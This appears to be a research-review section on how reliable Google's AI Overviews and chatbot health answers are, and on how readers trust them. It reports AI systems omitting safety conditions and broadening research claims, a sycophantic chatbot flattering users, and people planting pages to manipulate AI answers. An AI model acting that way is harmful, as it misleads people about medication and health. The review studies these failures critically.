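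Chatbots have mostly dropped medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's models show the drop more clearly, from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Across all years, answers about medication safety and drug interactions included disclaimers least often, at 2.5%.

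This decline does not show whether the cues that Hu and colleagues counted also became less common. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model is not a medical professional or cannot give medical advice, and deliberately left out suggestions to consult a doctor. An answer could therefore have a safeguard cue and no disclaimer, or the reverse.

A more prominent disclaimer wouldn't fix the Quelladol answer either. It might prompt some readers to ring a pharmacist, who would know about the four-tablet limit, but anyone who didn't ring still wouldn't know there was a limit.

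### When an overview and a snippet disagree

Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet for 322 of the baby care and pregnancy questions. Hu and colleagues found the two inconsistent in 32.3% of these cases. When they compared only the text that Google highlights, as a hurried reader might, the figure rose to 40.7%.

| Type of inconsistency | Whole answers | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
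| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Different numbers or times | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| Other mismatches, including different conditions | 11.8% | 14.9% |

More than half of the inconsistencies were about numbers, and some of those were mild. In one pair, the overview gave around six months as the age when babies can start on cereal, while the snippet listed cereal among the foods a child can eat by seven or eight months. A parent could accept both, so the rate of a third overstates how often Google gave dangerously conflicting advice. There were direct opposites in only about six of the 322 pairs, but one was about feta cheese, which can carry listeria and so cause a miscarriage. The overview described feta as unsafe in pregnancy, while the snippet listed it among safe dairy foods.

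The mismatched conditions matter more here, and either the overview or the snippet could be the one that omitted them. The overview on ice cream gave the conditions about pasteurised milk and raw egg, which the snippet left out. The overview on dummies described them as generally safe for sleeping babies but left out the snippet's advice to wait until breastfed babies were three or four weeks old and feeding well. On Alka-Seltzer, which contains aspirin, the overview said pregnant women should avoid it, while the snippet made an exception for those whose doctor had prescribed it.

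So an answer can lose a page's conditions even when it quotes the page instead of rewriting it. Highlighting can make the loss worse. In an answer about brie, the full text advised pregnant women to avoid soft cheeses with a white coating, but Google highlighted only the description of the cheeses and not the words "should avoid".

Comparing two answers can show that one of them omits a condition. If both omit it, the pair counts as consistent.

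Google seems to hold back some of its worse answers. In the code of the results pages, Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that Google had generated but not displayed. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also agreed with the snippet far less often, and many contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material.

### Overviews marked by doctors' criteria

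Agnoli and colleagues used a more demanding standard. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they searched Google for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Each question comes with a rubric in which doctors list what a good answer should include and avoid. In one rubric, an answer earns seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and in another, it loses eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

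GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decided which criteria each overview met. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{points for all criteria met, including negative ones}}{\text{sum of all positive points available}}$$

A doctor's rubric for Quelladol might give five points for the interval between tablets, seven for the daily limit and six for the exception for kidney disease. The short overview contains no false statements, but it would earn only 5 out of 18 points, or 28%, because it gives only the interval.

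The real overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness, which covers the key steps, caveats and warning signs that a doctor would expect. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and errors for the other 11%. If the same split applies to the average overview, which lost 45.8% of its accuracy points, roughly 41 percentage points were lost to omissions and 5 to errors.

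The mistakes were not trivial, though. For 2,065 of the overviews, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% made at least one such claim. The rate was highest, at 35.4%, for questions that test whether an answer goes into enough depth. The doctors presumably named mistakes they thought a model might make, so 22.2% is not an error rate for health answers in general.

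GPT-4.1 also graded 861 overviews on the broad criterion of whether they contained any factually incorrect information, and 93.4% passed. But 28% of those that passed contained one of the claims that doctors had warned against, so a grader evidently finds more problems when it is given specific claims to look for.

Overviews did much better with emergencies. They sent people to medical care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency-referral questions, and failed to in about 21. This is compatible with the low rate of cues in the baby care audit, since chest pain needs a referral and baby acne usually doesn't. Google's models also changed in the 17 months between the two sets of searches. A high referral rate has a drawback if overviews send too many other people for help, as staff at French poison centres complained.

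### What the low scores leave uncertain

HealthBench consists of long questions written for chatbots, with a median of 31 words and a maximum of 899. Some were conversations of several messages, which Agnoli and colleagues joined and submitted as one search. Few people use Google that way. But when the researchers looked only at single questions of 44 words or fewer, the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6%, almost the same as the overall 39.3%.

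Length is a bigger problem, and it lowers the overviews' scores. An overview averages 283 words, and the doctors wrote their criteria for somewhat longer chatbot replies. No answer of that length can cover a list of a dozen or more items, and a reader with a simple question may not want it to. The completeness score can't distinguish a sensible cut from a dangerous one unless the doctors assigned many more points to the item that is dangerous to omit.

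The evidence that the machine grading is accurate is also limited. GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another, but that test used general criteria shared by many questions. About 85% of the criteria in the audit were specific to one question, and the researchers, who had no clinical training, didn't check those by hand. The scores are better suited to comparing groups of answers than to judging how good any one of them is.

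### Good citations did not mean good answers

The estimate by Agnoli and colleagues that cited pages supported 56.7% of statements is a correction of HallOumi's stricter count, which was 47.1%. In the sample of 100 statements that people also checked, HallOumi had recognised 76.1% of those they judged supported and 90.9% of those they judged unsupported:

$$\frac{0.471+0.909-1}{0.761+0.909-1}\approx 0.567$$

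The corrected estimate rests on that small sample and, with its margin of error, ranges from 45.3% to 68.6%. It also covers only about half the text. Another 20.8% of statements were factual claims with no citation. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. HallOumi could not read Reddit or Quora threads, so the researchers left out statements that such pages might have supported.

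Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher with the doctors. The correlation between support and the combined accuracy and completeness score was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without sources scored 40.4% and those with sources 39.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the shorter questions there was a correlation, but only of 0.06.

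Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true at once. The web pages may be out of date or fail to reflect medical consensus, in which case following them closely wouldn't help. The model may answer mainly from what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Google says it links to pages that support what the model has written, which fits this last explanation. To tell the three explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the overviews with answers the same model gave without searching.

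A simpler reason to expect no link is that an answer as short as the Quelladol overview can have perfect support because it contains so little.

### Summaries that make research sound more general

A scientific finding comes with limits of its own, such as who took part, what dose they received and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

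- replacing a claim about particular participants with one about a whole category of people or things
- turning the past tense into the present
- turning a description into a recommendation

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It specified the two weekly doses tested, described the patients' other treatments and noted that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, but omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

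Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, 89 of Llama 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies increased the number of summaries with broad conclusions for most of them. The number rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

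Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who summarise articles for the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Journal Watch. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad conclusions, but 4.85 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the percentages would be smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would.

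Some of the changes are harmless. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and a model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. Peters and Chin-Yee count the change from past to present tense as broadening, but it makes little difference to the reader. They did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Their results show that models are more likely than expert summarisers to strip limits from research, but don't measure how often this leaves the reader with bad advice. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

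### Newer tests find the same imbalance

Later studies of medical AI also find more harm in what the answers leave out than in what they get wrong. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that look up sources before answering. They used 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, along with reworded versions. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

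Wu and colleagues measure the two kinds of error using the standard measures of precision and recall. Precision is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and recall is the share of necessary actions that the system recommends. Nearly all the systems had worse recall than precision. The four tools that search for sources made the fewest severe errors, so retrieval does not necessarily lead to omissions. But those tools are made for doctors, and the missing items were usually actions such as a test or a referral, not conditions cut from a web page.

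*IatroBench* (2026) scores six models separately for harmful advice and harmful omissions. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harmful advice, the lowest of the models listed, but 1.13 for harmful omissions. A model can improve its score for advice by saying less, but this can worsen its score for omissions. Another model did the scoring, and the headline result that every model averaged more than zero for omissions shows very little, because even a few harmful omissions could put a model above zero.

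Answers for patients can also be accurate but incomplete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports that Copilot's answers contained a median of 61.1% of the relevant information and Gemini's 73.8%. Both chatbots gave their least complete but most accurate answers to the question about precautions. In an older test, *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy*, the typical answer got the top mark for accuracy, but 9% of answers had critical omissions, such as a missing warning.

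*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) links omissions in mental health answers to long, natural-sounding messages and to signs of distress, so people who most need a full answer may be less likely to get one. Tests that use neat questions would then overstate how well the models perform.

### How to detect something that isn't there

Companies use a second model to judge answers because nobody can read millions of them by hand. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges notice omissions in the notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for an error in one, which was a removed fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

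The judge scored both notes, and the researchers counted how often it gave the flawed one a lower score. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the judge, the flawed note scored lower 79% to 94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts had been omitted. Asking the judge to check for completeness, or asking it eight times, helped only a little. Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Doctors don't seem to find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, they caught about a quarter to a third of each.

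The judge detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the recording's transcript and then searched the note for each one. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions, still missing nearly two thirds, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

Here is how each kind of check would treat the Quelladol overview.

| Check | Would it notice the lost limit and exception? |
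|---|---|
| Does the cited page support each statement? | No |
| Does the answer advise seeing a professional? | No. It finds no cue, but the hospital's full sentence has none either |
| Does the answer conflict with the featured snippet? | Only if Google shows a snippet that includes them |
| Has a research finding become more general? | No. The original was already a general recommendation in the present tense |
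| Does the answer meet a doctor's criteria? | Yes, if the doctor listed them |
| Does a model think that anything is missing? | Perhaps, but little better than chance in tests on medical notes |
| Is each fact from the source in the answer? | Probably, since the list would include both |

Deciding whether an omitted fact matters is easy when the source is one sentence, but a real overview draws on about eight pages and rightly leaves out most of what they contain. Models are bad at this without guidance. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate run with written instructions, two other models reached 0.66.

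In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) avoid writing such instructions by training a program on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. The program learns which sentences in a medical record clinicians tend to keep, then flags similar sentences that an AI summary has left out. The method's weakness is that clinicians forget things too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the consultations they described and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact.

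Checking a summary this way costs between 3 and 13 cents and takes nearly 20 seconds. That is too slow for an answer that has to appear at once, but checking all 7,583 overviews in the audit by Xu and colleagues would cost less than $1,000. Experts would first need to go through a large set of web pages and mark the warnings that a short answer must keep.

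## Studies of how readers use and trust AI answers

A wrong answer harms someone only if they believe it, don't discover the error and then act on it. Researchers have measured different steps in this process, mostly in different people, so combining their results takes some guesswork.

### What people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. Pew reran their 68,879 Google searches to see which produced an AI summary, and 18% did. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

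Pew collected the summaries in April, so some of them may differ from what people saw in March. It also counted clicks on only the first three cited links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data and found that the differences remained after accounting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that the summaries caused the differences. Google may show summaries for questions that a short text can answer, in which case people would have clicked less anyway.

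Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed that problem with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

On searches that triggered an overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when they could see it, a fall of 38%. The share of searches without any such click rose from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved much alike on searches that triggered no overview, which suggests that the extension wasn't changing their habits. A revised version of the paper from June puts the fall in clicks at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

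The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Afterwards, the two groups rated the quality of the information and the ease of finding it almost the same, so opening fewer pages didn't seem to leave people less satisfied.

The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode, where they made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. Many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or got around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory. But Google has since merged AI Mode with AI Overviews, so the result is a more useful hint about current behaviour than it was in January.

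### A click is not the same as a check

Before AI answers, people mostly clicked through to a page because the answer was there. The 38% fall in clicks is therefore probably due largely to people no longer needing to open another page, rather than to people giving up on checking facts, though neither team recorded why anyone clicked. The fall still matters because someone who opened a forum thread to read a baking tip would see the title "Wrong answers only" even if they hadn't meant to check anything.

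Readers can also click a link and still miss the problem with an answer. If the link leads to the careless blogger's list of baking secrets, the list will seem to confirm the bassoon tip. A baker who opens the serious baking site but stops reading at the sentence about baking powder will miss the line about altitude.

However, people can check an answer without opening a cited page, by asking someone, relying on what they already know or searching again, so the 1% is not the share of readers who check. In Pew's data, about two thirds of all searches led either to another Google page or to a site that wasn't in the results, but the data don't show which of those people doubted the answer.

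In Agarwal and Sen's data, people who could see overviews averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, about five more than the group without overviews, a difference well within the range of chance. If people often checked overviews by searching again, the difference should have been noticeably larger. Extra searches don't seem to have replaced many of the lost visits, although a small increase could have gone undetected.

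### Links that people trust without opening

Few readers open the links, but the links may still affect what they believe. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They randomly assigned each participant to receive answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that Google had returned for the text of the answer, while others got unrelated links from earlier participants' questions.

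Ding and colleagues found that citations raised trust in an answer by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and that one citation raised it as much as five. When the citations were random, the gain was 0.27 points smaller. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the remaining gain is only about 0.13 points. When people had looked at the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without any.

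Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and a check meant just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. The address may have put them off, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults, in March and April 2024. Each participant rated nine real answers from an early version of AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Everyone read the same text, but its presentation varied between groups. The table compares each group with people who saw a plain AI answer. Trust is the average of five ratings on a seven-point scale, including how accurate and how complete the answer seemed.

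| Presentation | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share | Change in time spent per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 seconds |
| With links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 seconds |
| After an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 | No clear change |
| With doubtful claims highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 seconds |
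| With the share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 | No clear change |

These effects are small. Li and Aral report that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the difference was 0.04 points and was not significant in one of their stricter statistical tests. The difference in willingness to share remained significant in that test.

Each person in the links group also saw three answers in which the researchers had replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. This is what one would expect if hardly anyone opened the links, since a broken link looks the same as a working one until someone clicks it.

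More worryingly, links raised people's trust in a wrong answer that the researchers hadn't altered. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI had included higher public spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation. One of its sources was an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", a title that could have alerted people to the mistake. Inflation was one of only three subjects, out of nine, on which links clearly raised trust.

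The effect of links also depends on the kind of question. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants judged pairs of answers before and after seeing different kinds of explanation. Naming the sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored the sources on matters of opinion. Requests for practical advice about cakes or cleaning products are mostly factual.

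### Experts, warnings and admissions of doubt

A named source might affect readers more than a numbered link. For an experiment in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same financial advice in the voices of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. They showed each of 285 American adults four pieces of advice, with the correct source label, a wrong one or none.

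An "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable by 0.225 standard deviations, while "AI" and "online community" labels had no clear effect. Writing in the community's voice instead of the AI's made the source seem less knowledgeable by 0.174 standard deviations. The effects of voice and label were mostly independent, so an expert label roughly offset this loss. A heading such as Google's "Expert Advice" could plausibly do the same for a forum post, though participants didn't see Google's panel.

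*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that the voice of the advice generally mattered more than its label. Readers found the financial planner's version clearer and better suited to the situation than the AI's, by 0.334 standard deviations, and worried less that it would harm or mislead them. Their trust in it and willingness to follow it were also about 0.3 points higher.

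The evidence is mixed on whether an overview makes a joke more believable by rewriting it in neutral prose. Readers associated the AI voice with a more knowledgeable source than the community voice, but they also found the AI voice less clear and more worrying.

Readers may trust a claim more when it is credited to people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, comments labeled "human" got an average trust rating of 3.69, compared with 2.88 for comments labeled "AI" and 2.71 for those with no label. If this result carries over to search, an overview that credits a joke to "bakers" could gain some trust by doing so, but the experiment didn't test sentences of that kind.

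Warnings have had disappointing results, at least in conversations with chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. A permanent banner identifying it as AI made no measurable difference to their opinion of it. A more explicit banner about flattery and its effects lowered their rating of the responses by 0.14 standard deviations but had little effect on their susceptibility to the advice. Although personal advice from a chatbot differs from a search result, the study gives little reason to expect much from the general disclaimer on health overviews, which many readers never reach.

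In Li and Aral's experiment, people trusted AI answers less when the answers admitted doubt. The researchers highlighted claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and in some of the answers that each participant read, they also highlighted well-supported claims in green. Trust fell most when only orange was used. But participants also spent less time on the highlighted answers, so they became more wary without looking more closely. Because participants rated each answer as a whole, the results don't show whether they doubted the right sentences.

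Readers also take cues from how sure an AI seems. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), about 200 people judged factual claims with an AI's help. Their confidence in their own decisions was about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 points higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

### From belief to action

Most of these experiments measure only what people say they would do. Kapadia and colleagues found that trust was the strongest predictor of willingness to follow the advice, but participants answered both questions in the same sitting, and the questions were about a fictional person's money. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by another team, in which AI summaries on mock search pages shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. That experiment comes closer to showing influence, but changing an opinion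 about a policy carries less risk than changing a medication.

Surveys mostly measure use. Kapadia and colleagues cite a survey of 4,000 American consumers in which 51% had used AI for financial advice or information, and another in which 18% of adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, and someone who used AI for information may have ignored the answer.

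The firmest evidence that people act on AI answers still comes from individual cases, such as Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert, the contract that Wolf River Electric says it lost, the bromide poisoning and the frightened callers to the Paris poison centre. These cases can't show how often this happens, but none of the people involved acted on anything that would have seemed to them like a joke.

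### Would anyone fall for it?

Defenders of AI Overviews can reasonably reply that readers laugh at the worst answers. The best-known person to eat glue pizza, Katie Notopoulos, did it for an article. The experiments also suggest that people take some account of risk. In the financial study, higher stakes increased worry about harm by 0.436 standard deviations, more than any label or voice did. Łajewska and Balog found that people relied heavily on their own knowledge when deciding what to trust.

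That defence works for glue because everybody knows what glue is. It works much less well for the inflation answer, which a reader would need some economics to reject, or for baking advice that has lost its altitude. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If *N* people read a wrong answer, a share *b* find it believable and a share *v* go on to visit a website, then the number who are left believing it is at least

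$$N\times b\times(1-v)$$

even if every visit exposes the mistake, and if believers visit websites as often as other readers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people visited a site after 28% of searches with an overview. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one reader in a thousand would believe the glue tip and half would believe the baking-powder tip. Out of 10,000 readers of each:

- Glue: 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.72 ≈ 7
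- Baking powder: 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.72 = 3,600

On these numbers, the plausible mistake could reach 500 times fewer people and still mislead as many. The two shares of believers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values. More clicking wouldn't change it either. If visits doubled, the baking advice would still mislead 2,200 people.

Some plausible answers also give readers no links to follow. In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 17.6% of overviews for high-risk questions cited no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones.

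### Who is more exposed

People who type whole questions see more AI answers. In Pew's data, an AI summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", 53% of searches with ten or more words, and only 8% of those with one or two. Children may well type whole questions, but this is an inference, since Pew, Li and Aral, and Kapadia and colleagues all studied adults. Children presumably also know less that would help them recognise a joke.

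Newcomers to a subject don't always trust AI answers more than experienced readers do. In Li and Aral's experiment, people without a college degree trusted AI answers less than graduates did, but links raised their trust more. An explanation of AI search that admitted some of its weaknesses increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. Kapadia and colleagues found that people were more favourable to advice about situations they knew. The advice in that study was meant to be sound in every version, though, so the result doesn't show how well experienced readers would spot bad advice. Newcomers may be just as cautious as experienced readers but unable to tell which sentences to doubt.

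Being comfortable with AI doesn't seem to keep people visiting the sources either. Overviews reduced clicks per search by 0.28 among participants who were comfortable with AI tools and by 0.15 among the rest. The reduction was also larger among people over 37 (0.32) than among younger people (0.18).

The case for worrying about people in a hurry rests mostly on inference. Li and Aral did not put participants under time pressure, but they found that people spent extra time on answers with links mainly for the first three answers, so people who see overviews every day may no longer spend that extra time. Chapekis and colleagues point out that an overview on a phone may not display any sources until the user presses "Show more". Agarwal and Sen studied only desktop computers, so their figures may not apply to someone using a phone while cleaning a mouldy washing machine with bleach.

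## Controls and the evidence that they work

A company that runs an answer engine can control its answers in seven ways. It can decide whether to answer, restrict the sources, give the model more context, set rules for the writing, check the draft, change what readers see, and correct mistakes afterwards. Google has described several changes of these kinds but has given few figures on their effect. Most of the evidence comes from outsiders who tested similar controls or noticed a failure.

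### Showing no answer

On 30 May 2024, after the glue and rocks answers, Google announced more than a dozen technical changes. It had improved its detection of nonsensical queries, restricted overviews for queries where they hadn't proved helpful, and refined when overviews appear for health questions. It also aimed not to show them for hard news. Readers lose little when Google withholds an overview, because they still get the ordinary links.

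Google seems to withhold overviews often. Xu and colleagues found markedly fewer overviews on politically sensitive topics in 2026, and Ahdritz and Kleiman noted that the glue and rocks questions still produced none in July 2025. Hu and colleagues found overviews hidden in the code of Google's results pages that were worse than the visible ones, so Google chooses which overviews to show better than chance would.

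The filter for unsuitable queries still misses odd ones. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, describes a Reddit user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got an overview that read like flirting. A month earlier, overviews had mishandled single words such as "ignore" and "remember". These answers were harmless, but the searches didn't need an AI answer, and the filter should have caught them. Blocks on particular wordings can also fail when people rephrase a query, as when the rocks answer came back for people who typed "consume" instead of "eat".

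Blocking overviews suits absurd questions better than risky ones, because a block on every dangerous subject would remove good answers along with bad ones. Someone who asks whether they can use vinegar after bleach needs to read "no" quickly, and an overview can put that word at the top of the page. In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, overviews sent people to medical care with suitable urgency in almost 95% of emergency questions. Neither kind of block would have stopped the original glue answer, because how to keep cheese on a pizza is an ordinary, safe question.

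### Restricting satire and forum posts

The same announcement by Google included limits on satire and humour, and on user-generated content "in responses that could offer misleading advice". Google did not say how it recognises either, or how tight the limits are.

Jokes have still got through since the May 2024 change, including the bees in the computer, the Cape Breton time zone and the boxing result from a satirical Facebook account. The limits may still have reduced the number of jokes, but nobody outside Google counted them before and after the change. The 2026 audit found that 14.2% of citations went to user-generated content, but there is no 2024 figure to compare this with.

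Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources has little to do with how well they support its claims, and reasoned that better sourcing alone therefore can't fix unsupported claims. This is a good argument against expecting a source filter to prevent invented claims, but it has little bearing on jokes. A joke that the model repeats accurately is a sourcing problem, and removing the page removes the joke unless somebody has copied it elsewhere, as ResFrac did with the Onion's joke about eating rocks.

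People who plant false pages can adapt. In May 2026 Google changed its spam policy to state that attempts to manipulate AI responses break its rules, according to beeweststudio's *The AI at Google is being manipulated* (2026), a blog's reworded copy of a column by the BBC's Thomas Germain. Offenders can lose their place in search results. Google called the change a clarification. The week the column came out, search consultant Lily Ray got Google to tell people that a colleague was good at building sandcastles. Another consultant, Harpreet Chatha, expected companies to move from blog posts to paid YouTube influencers.

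Excluding forums altogether would remove knowledge that official pages lack, although it would be simple and would have stopped the first glue answer. A dishwasher manual may explain that the filter turns to the left, but only another owner is likely to mention that it jams after three years of hard water, and how to free it without snapping the clip. A hospital page lists tiredness as a side effect, while a patient can say that it was worst on the third day and that she was glad to have cooked in advance. The forum where a troll recommended blinker fluid is also a likely place to find somebody who has repaired that turn signal. In the 2026 audit, user-generated content supplied more than a quarter of the citations about cars, so a ban would take a lot away from those answers.

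By 2026 Google was promoting forum posts again, in a panel it sometimes heads "Expert Advice". TechRadar's *A new search AI tool from Google will summarize tips from Reddit* lists other headings, including "Community Experiences" and "Perspectives on Natural Weeding". The panel can coexist with the 2024 limits, though it looks like a reversal of them. Google could restrict forum posts as material for the model's own prose while quoting more of them word for word, but it is unclear whether it does. TechRadar worried that small forums would lose the visits they depend on and close, leaving fewer people's experiences to quote.

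### Giving the model the rest of the thread

A less wasteful approach is to keep the forum post and give the model its context too: the board's name, the thread's title, the date, the username, a few replies and the type of site. The model then has to judge whether the author was serious. A model that saw the title "Wrong answers only" would be much more likely to recognize the bassoon comment as a joke.

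Zhou and colleagues built a research system to judge a writer's intent. It looks up similar texts that people have labelled sarcastic or sincere, and has a model write two or three sentences on why each deserves its label. Then it compares the new text with both groups and infers the likely situation and the background knowledge a reader would need. One of its categories is sarcasm that depends on knowledge. The blinker fluid joke belongs there, because readers need to know that turn signals are electric to recognize it as a joke.

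Instructions to consider intent helped one small model but made a larger one from the same family less accurate, and those experiments used artificial sarcasm rather than real threads. Reichman and colleagues also tried rewriting passages in a neutral tone, which would remove the clue that a passage is a joke.

Whole threads also give the model much more to read. If a comment has 30 words and its thread has 1,500, replacing eight comments with their threads increases the text per search from 240 words to 12,000. Adding just the title and two top replies might take only 40 words per comment, and would have been enough in the cake example. Copies of the joke on other sites would still get through.

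### Most flagged posts would be sincere

An engine could also run a joke detector over forum posts and drop whatever it flags. In the earlier example, one passage in a hundred was a joke. If jokes are ten times rarer, false alarms matter even more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 retrieved passages are jokes, and that the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the sincere ones.

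- Jokes flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Sincere posts flagged: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The share of flagged posts that are sincere is

$$\frac{499.5}{9+499.5}\approx 0.98$$

So about 98% of the posts the engine discarded would be sincere. For at least half the flagged posts to be jokes, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 9 of the 9,990 sincere posts, or less than 0.1%.

A flag is more useful as a reason to check a passage again. The engine could fetch the title and replies for only the 509 flagged passages instead of all 10,000, which would also avoid most of the extra reading. If this second check had the same error rates as the detector, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, the engine would drop 8 jokes and 25 sincere posts. Two of the ten jokes would still get through. In practice the two steps would share some mistakes, because a deadpan post with no replies is hard to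 judge at both.

How the engine treats a flagged post could also depend on how harmful the advice could be. It can keep a doubtful post about the best colour for a kitchen, but it should drop one that tells people to swallow something or mix it with bleach, even if the post is probably sincere.

### Keeping conditions and adding warnings

When writing an answer, the model can follow a rule to keep every condition in the same sentence as the instruction it limits. "Above 1,000 metres, cut the baking powder by a quarter" is safe even if the reader skims it or the display cuts the answer off after the first line. A condition three sentences later may be hidden behind the "Show more" button.

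General instructions to be accurate don't make models keep a source's qualifiers. In tests by Peters and Chin-Yee, most models produced more summaries with overly broad conclusions when given such an instruction. A narrower instruction to copy every "unless" and "up to" might work better, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test one.

Advertising law already has a rule like this. DeVerna and colleagues point out that American drug companies can't promote a prescription medicine to consumers without stating its risks alongside its benefits. They cite the rule mainly as a model for labelling AI-generated health content, but it would suit the text of an overview just as well.

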